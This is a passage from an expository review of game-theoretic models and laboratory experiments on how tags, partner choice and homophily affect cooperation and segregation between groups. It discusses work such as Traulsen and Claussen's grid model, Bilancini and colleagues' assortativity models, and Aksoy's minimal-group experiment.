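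| Cost of helping (b = 1) | Dissimilarity index | Correlation length, in sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.729 | 6.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.715 | 5.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.707 | 5.65 |

Traulsen and Claussen conclude that the scale of the separation depends largely on the size of the neighbourhood, not on the cost of cooperating. A discriminator surrounded by other discriminators earns b − c for each neighbour of its own colour. A higher cost reduces everyone's earnings by the same proportion, so the agent with the most neighbours of its own colour still scores highest, and others still copy it. The cost matters mainly while there are universal cooperators to exploit, and most of them disappear early.

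Random changes make the patches larger. When an agent's colour and strategy each had a 2 per cent chance of changing at random, small patches broke up, and the correlation length after 100 rounds was 8.95, compared with 5.85 without random changes. Letting agents update at different times instead of all at once did not alter the separation.

### Helping across the border again

Traulsen and Claussen then looked for a simple rule that would restore help between the groups. They first let an agent become a universal cooperator when all its neighbours shared its colour. Such an agent doesn't need to tell colours apart, and might save some effort by not doing so. But blue discriminators can easily invade a region of red universal cooperators. They take it over and become universal cooperators themselves, until red discriminators invade in turn. This cycle repeats endlessly and appears on the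 grid as rotating spirals. It resembles the succession of tags in the model of Riolo and colleagues.

Under the forecast rule, agents now respond to what their neighbours will be in the next round, after imitation. An agent becomes a universal cooperator if all its neighbours will share its colour. A universal cooperator defends itself by becoming a discriminator if at least two neighbours are about to exploit it.

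When the cost was below 0.4b, this rule led to a stable population in which red and blue universal cooperators, who help everyone, lived side by side. Allowing agents to refuse help thus increased the number of universal cooperators. Traulsen and Claussen compare the rule to tit-for-tat, which also withholds help from exploiters but can resume cooperation. Between 0.4b and 0.5b, universal cooperators held only parts of the grid, and above 0.5b discriminators were everywhere.

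The stable population also requires all agents to update at the same moment, probably because agents at a border copy the universal cooperators behind them. If both sides do this in the same round, they start helping each other and nobody is exploited. If one agent does it first, it faces three discriminators across the border and goes back to refusing them.

The colours stayed separate even though the discrimination that had separated them had ended and help now crossed the borders. The dissimilarity index was 0.719, almost the same as the 0.715 without the rule, and the correlation length rose from 5.85 to 8.32.

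The payoffs again show why. Every agent now gives help to eight neighbours and receives help from eight, so everybody earns 5.6, whether they live at a border or deep inside a patch, and nobody has a reason to copy another colour. Discrimination no longer drives the colours apart, but the existing patches have no reason to mix. Schelling suspected something similar about housing. He wrote that economic differences may separate two groups at first, but that removing those differences might not undo the segregation.

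This is stronger evidence for the claim that separation can persist without discrimination than for the claim that foresight can end discrimination. The forecast rule works in a population where everyone at least helps their own colour. Traulsen and Claussen point out that it could not keep cooperation stable in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma on a grid, because cheaters always earn more than the cooperators next to them.

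### When agents can also move

Schelling's people move but do not cooperate, while Traulsen and Claussen's agents cooperate but do not move. In *Transitions between homophilic and heterophilic modes of cooperation*, agents do both, and their preference about neighbours evolves instead of being fixed in advance. Ichinose and colleagues placed green and red agents in equal numbers on a grid of 50 by 50 sites, 90 per cent of them occupied. Every agent keeps its colour for good but has three traits that can change:

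- its probability of cooperating with a neighbour of its own colour
- its probability of cooperating with a neighbour of the other colour
- its preference for similar or different neighbours, from 1 (only similar) through 0 (indifferent) to −1 (only different)

An agent plays with its eight neighbours, then copies all three traits, with small random errors, from the highest scorer among them and itself. It then decides whether to move. An agent with a preference of 0.4 moves when more than 60 per cent of its neighbours have the other colour, and one with a preference of −0.4 moves when more than 60 per cent have its own colour. It goes to a random empty site, which may be no better than the one it left.

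Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 1 plus an extra amount, called the temptation, and the cooperator gets nothing. These payoffs differ from those of a donation game. At the start, half of the agents cooperate only with their own colour and half only with the other colour.

As the temptation rises, the outcome changes several times:

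| Temptation | Pattern on the grid | Whom agents help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Segregated | Their own colour |
| Rising to 0.26 | Segregated or mixed, and fully mixed at 0.26 | Increasingly the other colour |
| 0.26 to 0.42 | Segregated | The other colour at first, then their own |
| Above 0.42 | Random | Both colours to a similar, limited extent |

With no temptation, an agent gains no more by cheating a cooperator than by cooperating with her, but it still does better near others that help it. Agents that help their own colour can find helpful neighbours easily, because any solid patch of their colour will do. Agents that help only the other colour need a more intricate pattern. If the colours alternate in single rows, for example, such an agent has six helpful neighbours out of eight, compared with all eight for an own-colour helper in a solid patch. Schelling had noticed the same difficulty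 when he made the people in his model prefer mixed neighbourhoods. They needed many more moves to settle down, and more of them could not be satisfied.

A little temptation weakens the solid patches. A green agent that helps only reds cheats in a green patch, because it takes help from all its neighbours and gives them none. With eight helpful neighbours and a temptation of 0.1, it earns 8.8, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 8. Ichinose and colleagues argue that agents respond to this exploitation by helping the other colour, and at a temptation of 0.26 the colours form a maze of narrow, interlocking strips. This argument explains the maze's success less well than the patches' failure, since an agent that helps only its own colour could exploit the maze in much the same way.

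At temptations between 0.26 and 0.42, helping the other colour is no longer enough to keep cheating down. Partway through a run, the population switches to helping its own colour and separates into patches, with the least cooperative agents surviving only at the edges. Above 0.42, clustering no longer protects cooperators, and colours are scattered at random. Even at a temptation of 1, agents still cooperate with either colour with an average probability of about 0.4.

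In every segregated outcome, the average preference was above 0.4. An agent with a preference of 0.4 moves when fewer than 40 per cent of its neighbours share its colour, and a stronger preference raises this minimum. A minimum of 40 per cent is within the range where Boke and colleagues found that segregation typically begins, although their agents looked at much larger neighbourhoods.

In the model's mixed outcome, agents preferred mixed neighbourhoods but still discriminated, against their own colour instead of the other. They helped only neighbours of the other colour, so the population was integrated but not cohesive.

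Chance also affects which outcome a population reaches. At a temptation of 0.1, 91 of 100 runs ended in segregation, although the runs differed only in their random starting positions and later chance events. The average levels of cooperation at low temptations may therefore combine segregated and unsegregated populations, and might not match the level in any single population.

To test whether movement alone was responsible, Ichinose and colleagues let agents move at random, regardless of their neighbours' colour. At a temptation of 0.1, a little random movement raised cooperation slightly, but cooperation stayed well below its level when agents moved by colour. When the chance of moving at random was 0.3 or less, agents that helped only the other colour always won. At this temptation, moving by colour therefore increased cooperation and usually directed it towards an agent's own group.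 The comparison covers only this one temptation, so it does not show whether moving by colour helps as much at others.

Segregation also depended on the number of colours and the size of each agent's neighbourhood. With three or four colours, when the temptation was low, agents helped other colours and stayed mixed, because most of the agents they met had a different colour. They separated only when the temptation was between about 0.3 and 0.5. Extending the neighbourhood from the eight nearest sites to the surrounding 24 made mixed patterns more common at every temptation.

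## Does choosing partners by conduct avoid separation by group?

In these models, the hat colours separate because agents respond to colour when deciding whom to help or where to live. Choosing partners by conduct separates cooperators from cheaters instead. Choosing by conduct also separates the colours if colour predicts how people behave or how long they stay.

### Leaving cheaters

*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) lets players leave their partners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each pair plays a donation game every round. After each round, the partnership ends by chance with probability 1 − δ, and either player may also choose to end it. Everyone without a partner then gets a random new one before the next round. Players know nothing about a new partner's past, and there are no tags, so they can respond only to how their current partner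 behaves.

The option to leave also helps cheaters. If everyone in a population cooperated from the first round, a cheater could take the benefit b, leave, and do the same to the next partner, so no such population is stable.

One solution is a strategy that Graser and colleagues call c1. A player using it defects in the first round of every partnership, cooperates from the second, and leaves if her partner defects after that. The first round is wasted, and a cheater who keeps losing partners has to repeat it with each new one.

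Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.8, so that a partnership lasts five rounds on average if nobody leaves. Two of these cautious cooperators earn nothing in the first round and 2 each in every later one, an average of 1.6 per round. A lone cheater among them gets 3 in the second round, if the partnership lasts that long, and then has to start again, so she averages 1.33. With these values of b and c, cautious cooperators can resist her whenever δ is above 0.5.

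When players can leave their partners, the population becomes sorted even though new partners meet at random. Suppose that half of the players are cautious cooperators and half always cheat. Two cautious cooperators stay together for five rounds on average, and so do two cheaters, because these cheaters never leave. A mixed pair lasts only 1.8 rounds on average. So at any moment, a cautious cooperator is paired with another cautious cooperator with probability 5/(5 + 1.8) = 0.74, while a cheater is paired with one with probability 0.26. The assortment r is 0.47, and cautious cooperators earn 1.06 per round, compared with 0.35 for cheaters.

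Players could also punish a cheater by staying with her and never cooperating again. This is worse for a lone cheater, who then averages 0.48 per round instead of 1.33 because she can't move on to new victims. But it doesn't sort the population by conduct. With the same payoffs, players who punish by staying gain on cheaters only once they exceed 12.5 per cent of the population, while 5 per cent is enough for players who punish by leaving.

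Graser and colleagues then let strategies evolve in populations of 100, for many combinations of δ and b/c, with b/c between 1 and 6. On average, cooperation was 42 per cent higher with the option to leave than without it, and it was not lower for any combination. The average increase would be slightly smaller if b/c went up to 7. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, an early simulation study, had left open whether the effects of choosing partners depended on its rules for choice and refusal. The newer result is better evidence on this point because strategies could evolve towards almost any pattern of cooperating, defecting and leaving.

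In both versions, populations repeatedly collapsed into universal cheating and then recovered, but they recovered sooner when players could leave. Where everyone cheats, a cheater who leaves after every round does as well as one who stays, so leavers can spread by chance. Once leavers are common, a cautious cooperator who stays after the first round and finds that her partner has stayed too has probably met another cautious cooperator.

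### When a hat predicts conduct

Suppose these players wear green or blue hats but ignore hat colour when choosing partners. If both colours have the same share of cooperators, half of all partnerships mix the colours, just as under random matching. But if 90 per cent of green-hatted players and 10 per cent of blue-hatted players are cautious cooperators, then with the same payoffs, 65 per cent of a green-hatted player's partners also wear green.

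A player who notices this pattern may stop choosing players in blue hats and so avoid some bad partnerships. This is statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual by the average of her group. It excludes the one blue player in ten who would have been a good partner. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) suggests that people may also apply such judgements irrationally, because they have limited capacity to process information.

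### When partnerships within a group last longer

Groups can also separate because partnerships between them are shorter. *Partner selection and evolution of out-group avoidance* (Takesue, 2024) simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma with two groups, in which partnerships within a group were more likely to continue than those between groups. In each round, an agent cooperates, defects, or leaves to look for another partner, depending on its current partner's group and what happened in the last round.

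Agents evolved cooperative strategies with partners from their own group, such as tit-for-tat and "out-for-tat", which responds to defection by leaving. They left partners from the other group as soon as the pair had formed, before seeing how those partners behaved. The model assumes no hostility between the groups. Takesue suggests that such avoidance might explain why people favour their own group even when they have nothing against the other.

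A difference in how long partnerships last can be enough to give gardeners a reason to reject the other hat colour. Suppose that all the gardeners are cautious cooperators, and that partnerships last ten rounds on average within a colour and 2.5 rounds between colours. The first round of each partnership is worth nothing, and every later round is worth 2. A gardener averages 1.8 per round with her own colour and 1.2 with the other. If she accepts everyone, she averages 1.68. If she leaves gardeners of the other colour at once and finds a new partner before the next round, she averages 1.8.

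Her gain is small, and it depends on finding new partners quickly. If she lost a round each time she refused a partner, she would average 1.64, slightly less than if she accepted everyone.

Takesue's model assumes the difference in how long partnerships last rather than producing it as a result. Among people, it might arise because members of a group live near one another or share a language. Measures that helped mixed partnerships last would then weaken the reason for avoiding them, even if nobody changed their opinion of the other group.

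### When mixing has a cost

Partners from different groups can also have more difficulty during an interaction, for instance because they speak different languages or rest on different days. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Wu (2018), in *The Interplay of Cultural Intolerance and Action-Assortativity for the Emergence of Cooperation*, combined such a cost with sorting by conduct. Their population has two cultures, the larger making up a share β. With probability p, a person meets someone who takes the same action as she does. Otherwise, she meets a random member of the population. Nobody can treat partners differently because of their culture, as under an effective anti-discrimination law. When two people from different cultures meet, each loses d. The paper calls this cost cultural intolerance, although it may only reflect trouble communicating.

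Without the penalty d for meeting someone from the other culture, the model gives the usual assortment condition, p > c/b. With the penalty, a person's action also affects which culture she meets. Suppose her own culture cooperates and the other cheats. If she cooperates, her sorted meetings are with cooperators from her own culture, and if she cheats, they are with cheaters from the other. She therefore does better by cooperating when p(b + d) > c. A member of the cheating culture would meet the other culture more often if she cooperated, so she does better by cooperating only when p(b − d) > c.

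Bilancini and colleagues derive these conditions for a stable outcome:

- Everyone cooperates if sorting is strong enough to outweigh both the cost of helping and the cost of mixing: p ≥ c/(b − βd).
- Everyone cheats if sorting is weak: p ≤ c/(b + βd).
- One culture cooperates and the other cheats if sorting is in between: c/(b + d) ≤ p ≤ c/(b − d).

The ranges overlap. For b = 3, c = 1, d = 1 and a majority of 60 per cent, they are:

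| Sorting by action, p | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Everyone cheats |
| 0.25 to 0.28 | Everyone cheats, or only one culture cooperates |
| 0.28 to 0.42 | Only one culture cooperates |
| 0.42 to 0.50 | Everyone cooperates, or only one culture does |
| Above 0.50 | Everyone cooperates |

If mixing had no cost, the population would switch from cheating to cooperating at p = 0.33. The cost makes one culture cooperate when p is slightly below this value and one culture cheat when p is slightly above it. It also reduces contact between cultures. At p = 0.35, 31 per cent of pairs are mixed, compared with 48 per cent under random matching.

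Either culture can be the one that cooperates. The condition is the same for both, so the outcome depends on how each happened to behave at the start. An observer would find that culture predicted behaviour perfectly, and might wrongly conclude that something in the cheating culture made its members cheat.

The effect is weaker if people also meet their own culture more often for other reasons. If, with probability q, people meet someone from their own culture whatever they do, (1 − q)d replaces d in the conditions, because their actions make less difference to whom they meet. The paper proposes the model as one explanation of why segregation persists in countries with anti-discrimination laws. It shows that this could happen, but does not estimate p or d for any real population.

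### Why small groups favour their own

People in that model have to treat both cultures alike. *Strategy assortativity and the evolution of parochialism* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Tampieri, 2024) drops this restriction and the cost of mixing. A strategy in this paper is a list of the groups a person helps. With probability p she meets someone with exactly the same list, and otherwise someone at random. A person who lists only her own group is called "parochial", which is the same as a discriminator in the terms used here.

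Suppose that her group makes up a share β of the population. In a sorted meeting, two discriminators with the same list earn b − c each, whereas two cheaters earn nothing. In a random meeting, the help she receives depends on her group, not on her strategy, so discriminating only adds the cost c whenever her partner belongs to her group. This happens with probability β. Discriminating is therefore better than cheating when p(b − c) > (1 − p)βc, which is the same as

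p > βc/(b − c(1 − β))

In words, sorting has to be strong enough for the gains among like-minded members to cover the cost of helping members who may be cheaters. A small group needs less sorting because its members seldom meet by chance. With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are:

| Group's share of the population | Sorting needed, p |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.29 |
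| 100% | 0.33 |

If p is 0.2, members of a 20 per cent minority cooperate with each other, while the 80 per cent majority cheats everyone. Splitting that majority into two groups of 40 per cent would lower its threshold to 0.17, and members of each new group would start to cooperate, but only with each other.

Universal cooperators disappear in this model however strong the sorting is, as long as some meetings are random, because discriminators receive as much help as universal cooperators and give less. Universal cooperation is possible in the 2018 model because people sort by action, so cooperators from both cultures tend to meet. In this model people sort by strategy, so a universal cooperator and a discriminator do not count as similar, even if each would help the other.

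Sorting by strategy also separates the groups. If every group discriminates, all members of a group have the same list and no outsider shares it, so sorted meetings occur only within groups. This result depends on treating "help green" and "help blue" as different strategies. If both counted as "help your own colour", sorting would bring green and blue discriminators together, and they would refuse to help each other.

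### Preferences that make people sort themselves

Both these models take the amount of sorting as given. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, derive it from people's preferences, which determine whom they choose as partners and how they treat them. The resulting payoffs determine which preferences spread. An outcome is stable if no one gains by breaking an agreement with her partner and no two people would both prefer to pair up with each other.

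One successful preference combines a concern for the pair with a preference for one's own kind. Let a and a′ be the actions of a person and her partner, and let π be the payoff. Her utility is:

- π(a, a′) + π(a′, a) if her partner has the same preference
- 0 if her partner does not

She wants the pair's total payoff to be as high as possible, but only when her partner is like her. Wang and Wu call this preference "parochial efficient".

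They prove that people with this preference earn on average at least as much as people with any rival preference, whatever each group's share of the population. The result holds for every symmetric two-player game with finitely many actions. Let m be the largest total a pair can earn, which is 2(b − c) in a donation game. People with the preference choose one another and earn this total, so they average m/2. No pair can earn more than m, so the rivals cannot average more than m/2.

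The result also holds when preferences are hidden and people can see only public labels, which may be imprecise. In every stable outcome, people pair only with others who share their label. Someone who cares only about partners of her own kind gets nothing from any other partner, so she loses nothing by trying a person who might be of her kind.

Another preference is for the largest total for the pair and, among outcomes with that total, the most for oneself. This preference does equally well when preferences are visible. When they are hidden, it can fail in games where the best joint result gives one partner more than the other. The person with the smaller share may stay with her current partner because a new one could be worse.

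Cooperation does not always require a preference for one's own kind. In a donation game, the outcome with the largest total payoff gives both partners the same amount. Wang and Wu's results imply that in such a game, if preferences are visible, people who want the largest total with any partner also do at least as well as their rivals. They still avoid cheaters, because a pair that includes a cheater earns less.

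Another of their examples is a population with two equally common types, each of which cares about a partner's payoff only if the partner is of the other type. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each player 3. Everyone pairs with the other type and cooperates, so partner choice produces both cooperation and complete mixing. If one type becomes too common, its surplus members have to pair with each other, defect and get 3, so that type shrinks again.

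The types in this model are preferences, not groups such as hat colours. Sorting by preference separates groups only if their members tend to want different things or have different labels. The model assumes people can find and approach one another without effort. If searching is hard, they may settle for partners they would otherwise leave.

### Fewer chances to learn, and less help in private

In evolutionary models, isolating cheaters reduces their payoffs and therefore their numbers. But people can also change their behaviour, and isolation may make this harder. *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple* (2022) simulated 160 agents in 20 teams. At the start, 40 per cent were inclined to cooperate and the rest to cheat, but all learned from their results. Three times in each run, dissatisfied agents left their teams, and the most cooperative teams received the leavers who seemed most cooperative.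 Agents also played two-player games with contacts from a separate network.

When teams could see how agents who left other teams had behaved, agents became about three times as likely to share a team with their own type as with the other. Agents inclined to cooperate then cooperated more. Those inclined to cheat hardly changed, although being excluded from good teams gave them a reason to change.

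When teams could see only how cooperative an agent's old team had been, cooperative agents in uncooperative teams had trouble leaving. Their teammates' cheating had taught them to defect, and the team's record counted against them. A network that mostly linked agents of the same type, and in which agents played only with others who had behaved similarly, helped them show that they would cooperate.

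This solution made things worse for the agents inclined to cheat, at least in the paired games. In a random network, they often met cooperators. Repeated meetings soon raised their chance of cooperating to about 50 per cent, and from there they could settle into lasting cooperation. In the network of similar agents, they mostly met each other and learned to cooperate less often. But their cooperation within teams did not fall noticeably, so the simulation is evidence only that they lost opportunities to learn in pairs.

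Easily replaced partners also receive less help in private, and the model in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* gives the size of this effect. A partner may become unavailable, for example through illness. The partnership continues with probability w, and a helper can raise this probability by Δw at a cost of a. If the partner is lost, the helper finds a replacement with probability f. Helping in secret pays when

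(1 − f) × Δw × (b − c)/(1 − w) > a

The last fraction is the value of the continuing partnership.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.8, and help raises the chance of keeping the partner from 80 to 90 per cent. A gardener who could never replace her neighbour should spend up to an hour helping him in secret, but no more than six minutes if she has a 90 per cent chance of replacing him.

If others can see her and treat a refusal to help as cheating, she should be willing to spend much more: nine hours if she could not replace him, and 9.9 if she has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The option of a new partner increases visible help only if d, now the probability that observers hold a refusal against her, exceeds Δw/(1 − w), which is 0.5 in this example. Below that value, being able to replace a partner reduces visible help as well.

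The same formula implies that secret help will favour a gardener's own group if partnerships within it last longer. In the earlier example, partnerships lasted an average of ten rounds within a hat colour and 2.5 between colours. If a gardener has one neighbour of each colour and can't replace either, help that raises her chance of keeping a neighbour by ten percentage points is worth up to two hours of her time when he wears her colour and half an hour when he wears the other, even if both have always watered her plot.

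## What happens when people choose partners in experiments?

Every model of partner choice makes assumptions about how individuals pick, keep and leave partners, and experiments can test whether people behave that way. In *Homophily and segregation in cooperative networks*, Melamed, Munn and colleagues (2020) tested both whether a preference for one's own group supports cooperation and whether it divides the population. Research on cooperation in networks had mostly looked at cooperators who seek out other cooperators, but Melamed and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory usually sort by attributes such as ethnicity or religion.

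In one study, researchers combined a large online experiment with an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals who each follow set rules. Homophily, the preference for one's own group, increased cooperation even after they allowed for the other main influences on it. It also guided the choice of new contacts, so networks became more clustered, meaning that two contacts of the same person were more likely to know each other. Homophily also affected segregation between the groups. Segregation is a property of a whole network, so a simulation is useful for studying it. The simulation can show what participants' choices add up to among more people, or over a longer time, than an experiment can cover.

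People can also cooperate in changing networks without any group labels. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, found very high rates of cooperation when participants could drop cheaters and form new ties, even if they knew nothing about anyone's reputation. The experiment had 1,979 online participants and 16 conditions, according to Northwestern University. Cooperation was equally high in fixed networks when participants could decide separately how to treat each contact. Refusing to help a cheater can apparently substitute for leaving her, as the overlap between partner choice and partner control would suggest. So people can also reach cooperation by responding to conduct, and the homophily in the 2020 study adds to that cooperation.

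### How much people favour their own group

Most experiments on group identity assign partners and then compare how people treat members of their own group with how they treat members of another. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation*, pooled many such studies. On average, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with their own group, a small to medium effect.

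The difference was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's payoff depends on what the other does, and 0.19 in games where one person decides how much to give. It was also larger when both people knew each other's group than when only one did. Both results suggest people favour their own group partly because they expect its members to favour them in return. Even with a difference of 0.42, levels of cooperation with the two groups overlap a lot. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person facing her own group cooperates more than about 66 per cent of people facing the other group. Without favouritism, the figure would be 50 per cent.

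Not every visible difference has this effect. *Differences in Cooperation and Reputation Formation in Heterogeneous and Homogeneous Groups* reports three studies in which 875 participants played a public goods game in groups that were mixed or uniform in gender, race or age. In this game, each player decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone, including those who put in nothing. Whether a group was mixed did not significantly affect its members' reputations. People reciprocated differently in mixed and uniform groups, but mostly because they varied in how lenient they were towards non-cooperators. The exception was race, where White participants cooperated more with cooperative partners who were White than with those who were Black.

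### Choosing a group before playing

Experiments that assign partners may exaggerate how badly people treat outsiders, because in daily life people who dislike another group can often avoid it. Aksoy tested this in *Effects of Heterogeneity and Homophily on Cooperation* with 186 people in Oxford, three quarters of them students. Aksoy showed them pairs of paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky and divided them into two groups by their preferences. Psychologists call these minimal groups, because members have no reason to favour each other beyond a trivial label.

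The participants then played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Helping cost 5 tokens and gave the partner 15, the same ratio of benefit to cost as on the allotment. There were four treatments:

- **mixed**: partners came alternately from a participant's own group and the other group
- **choice**: before each round, participants chose which group their partner would come from
- **isolated**: all partners came from a participant's own group
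- **control**: there were no groups

Participants played ten rounds without learning what anyone else had done. They later played ten more in which they saw how often members of each group had cooperated with each group. In the choice treatment, participants chose a partner from their own group just over 70 per cent of the time.

The next table shows how much participants favoured their own group, measured as the odds of cooperating with a member divided by the odds of cooperating with an outsider. A value of 1 means equal treatment.

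| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned partners (mixed)** | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| **Chosen partners (choice)** | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The 0.7 is not significantly different from 1, so participants who chose their partners and received no feedback treated the two groups about equally. The 1.9 is significant only by a one-sided test, which Aksoy used because the theory had predicted the direction. Choosing partners therefore led to more separation between the groups, but less discrimination when members of different groups did meet.

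Aksoy explains this with a model in which people care somewhat about their partner's payoff. Let θ be the weight a person gives to her partner's tokens relative to her own. She helps if 15θ > 5, or θ > 1/3. This threshold is c/b, as in the assortment condition, with θ in place of r. People differ in their θ, and most have a higher θ for members of their own group.

In one of Aksoy's examples, the average θ is 0.3 for a person's own group and 0.1 for outsiders. The model then predicts:

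| | Cooperation within groups | Cooperation between groups | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assigned partners, half from each group** | 46% | 22% | 34% |
| **Chosen partners, a quarter from the other group** | 55% | 50% | 54% |

Most people who would cheat an outsider choose partners from their own group, so the few who choose outsiders tend to treat them well. Letting people choose partners raises overall cooperation because a person tends to choose the group she cares about more. She then cooperates if she cares enough about at least one of the groups, whereas an assigned partner often comes from the group she cares about less.

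The experiment confirms that choice narrows the gap between groups. It gives less support to the prediction that choice also increases cooperation within them. Aksoy estimates that participants who could choose their partners cooperated slightly less with their own group than participants with assigned partners did, though these estimates are imprecise.

Compared with people in the control treatment, participants in the rounds with feedback cooperated significantly less with assigned outsiders and no more with their own group. This differs from the meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues, which attributes favouritism to extra help for insiders rather than worse treatment of outsiders. The meta-analysis is the better guide on this point because Aksoy had no hypothesis about the control treatment.

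After each set of rounds in pairs, participants played a public goods game in fours, with two members from each group and no choice of partners. Without feedback, they cooperated about equally often in every treatment. With feedback, the odds of cooperating were about 12 times higher in the isolated treatment than in the mixed one, and 5.6 times higher than in the choice treatment.

Isolated participants had never seen the other group refuse to cooperate with theirs, whereas participants in the mixed treatment had just watched this happen over ten rounds. Aksoy concludes that knowing about a bad history between groups does more damage than merely having two groups. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the standard error implies that its true size could be anywhere from 2 to 70 times. The comparison with the choice treatment is weaker still and would narrowly fail a two-sided test.

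### How a meaningless symbol becomes informative

A preference for Klee's paintings does not reveal whether someone will cooperate. In *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008) studied how an arbitrary symbol could come to predict its bearer's behaviour. Their participants played a coordination game, in which two people do well if they choose the same behaviour. Different behaviours suited different participants, and nobody could see which one suited a partner. They could see each other's symbols, which meant nothing at first.

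When participants could choose their symbols freely, those with the same needs gradually adopted the same symbol, and the symbol became an accurate guide to behaviour. Participants then had a strong incentive to look for partners with their own symbol, and they did. When symbols did not become a reliable guide, participants showed little or no favouritism.

This supports the claim that people use tags as evidence about conduct. But in a coordination game, nobody gains by misleading a partner. Someone who displays the wrong tag is matched with people who behave differently from her, and she and her partners all lose. In a donation game, cheaters gain by copying a generous group's tag, so tags could become unreliable if people are free to choose them.

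It is less clear why Aksoy's participants discriminated so strongly by uninformative labels. Aksoy took extra steps to make them identify with their groups, and afterwards they reported feeling closer to their own group. They may also have expected others to discriminate. In a social dilemma, expecting one's own group to cooperate more can be self-fulfilling, even if the label predicts nothing at the start.

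### Does identity matter less once people see conduct?

If people use labels as a substitute for information, they should rely on them less as they get to know one another. Chen, Lane and McDonald (2024), in *Social Identity in Network Formation*, followed this process over 25 rounds. They recruited 384 people, mostly students at two Chinese universities, and placed them in 32 societies of 12. They split each society into two groups of six based on members' preferences between pieces by Bach, and group members then chatted online to strengthen their sense of belonging.

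In each round, participants first adjusted their ties. A new tie needed both people's consent, but either could end an existing one, and neither step cost anything. Participants considering a new tie saw only the other person's group and an identity code. Those deciding whether to keep a tie also saw that neighbour's contribution in the previous round.

Participants then chose one of four levels of contribution, which applied to all their neighbours at once. They could therefore favour their own group in choosing whom to meet, but could not treat individual neighbours differently. For a participant with five neighbours, the payoffs in yuan were:

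| | Most neighbours contribute fully | Most neighbours contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **She contributes fully** | 111.0 | 18.5 |
| **She contributes nothing** | 122.5 | 30.0 |

Five neighbours was the most profitable number as long as most of them contributed something, and participants averaged 4.3.

Chen and colleagues varied whether participants began with two neighbours from their own group or two from the other, and whether each tie had a 30 or an 80 per cent chance of being open to change in any round. The table's third column shows how often participants invited someone when they had the opportunity. Contributions are percentages of the maximum.

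| First neighbours | Chance that a tie can change | Invitations: own group v other group | Share of neighbours from own group, rounds 6–25 | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 80% | 40% v 34% | 61% | 73% |
| Own group | 30% | 50% v 47% | 50% | 62% |
| Other group | 80% | 37% v 31% | 49% | 75% |
| Other group | 30% | 50% v 44% | 45% | 70% |

Each participant could meet five members of her own group and six of the other, so if ties were random, 45 per cent of her neighbours would belong to her own group. The actual share was far higher only in societies that started out segregated and could change quickly. It was no higher than chance in societies that started out mixed and changed slowly.

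Participants preferred to invite members of their own group in all four treatments. The gap was only four to six percentage points, but the relative difference grows when both people must agree to a tie. If the two decide independently, invitation rates of 39.5 per cent within groups and 33.9 per cent between groups mean that about 16 per cent of possible ties within groups form, compared with about 11 per cent of those between groups.

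This preference weakened over time. It was significant in all four treatments in rounds 2 to 5, but in only one by rounds 22 to 25. The networks still stayed about as segregated as they had been after the first few rounds, because most participants by then had as many neighbours as they wanted and made few changes. In the last eight rounds, the share of own-group neighbours was still nine percentage points lower in societies that had begun with mixed ties than in those that had begun segregated. Similarly, Traulsen and Claussen's patches of colour lasted longer than the discrimination that created them.

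Networks became more segregated when ties were easier to change. Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite, because more changes mean more contact with the other group. The difference came partly from how people ended ties. When ties changed quickly in networks that began segregated, participants' odds of ending a tie with a neighbour were less than half as high if the neighbour belonged to their own group. The evidence for this bias was weaker in networks that began mixed. When ties changed slowly, group membership made no significant difference, and people tended to drop neighbours who contributed little.

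They suggest that people with few opportunities to change their ties fear being stuck with a free rider. This is plausible because, after a tie came up for review, people would wait an average of 3.3 rounds for the next chance to change it in the slow societies, but only 1.25 in the fast ones. Chance also contributed to the size of the difference between treatments, though not to its direction, because the computer happened to offer more opportunities to drop outsiders in one treatment and insiders in another.

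The payoffs may have weakened the incentive to choose partners by conduct, because they depended on the most common contribution among a participant's neighbours. One free rider among five neighbours usually didn't reduce the participant's payoff. In an ordinary public goods game, every free rider reduces the total, so people might give more weight to conduct and less to identity.

Segregation did not increase cooperation. Societies that started out mixed contributed slightly more than those that started out segregated, but neither contributions nor earnings differed significantly. In the 2020 study by Melamed and colleagues, by contrast, homophily promoted cooperation. Within the societies that began segregated, participants did contribute more when more of their neighbours belonged to their own group. But people in all four treatments could leave free riders, and this, rather than group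 identity, seems to have sustained most of the cooperation. In the final round, when participants could no longer lose neighbours, more of them contributed nothing.

### When everyone wants the same partners

Pairs can also end up alike when few people want a similar partner. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, 336 participants played in groups of eight for 24 rounds. Each had an endowment of 75 or 25 units per round and a productivity factor of 1.7 or 1.3, by which the experimenters multiplied her contributions. Partners shared the result equally. Half of the groups had assigned partners. In the others, participants ranked the four types of partner before each round, and a computer matched them by mutual preference.

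A partner who contributes everything is worth half of her endowment times her productivity:

| Endowment | Productivity | Value to her partner |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 63.75 |
| High | Low | 48.75 |
| Low | High | 21.25 |
| Low | Low | 16.25 |

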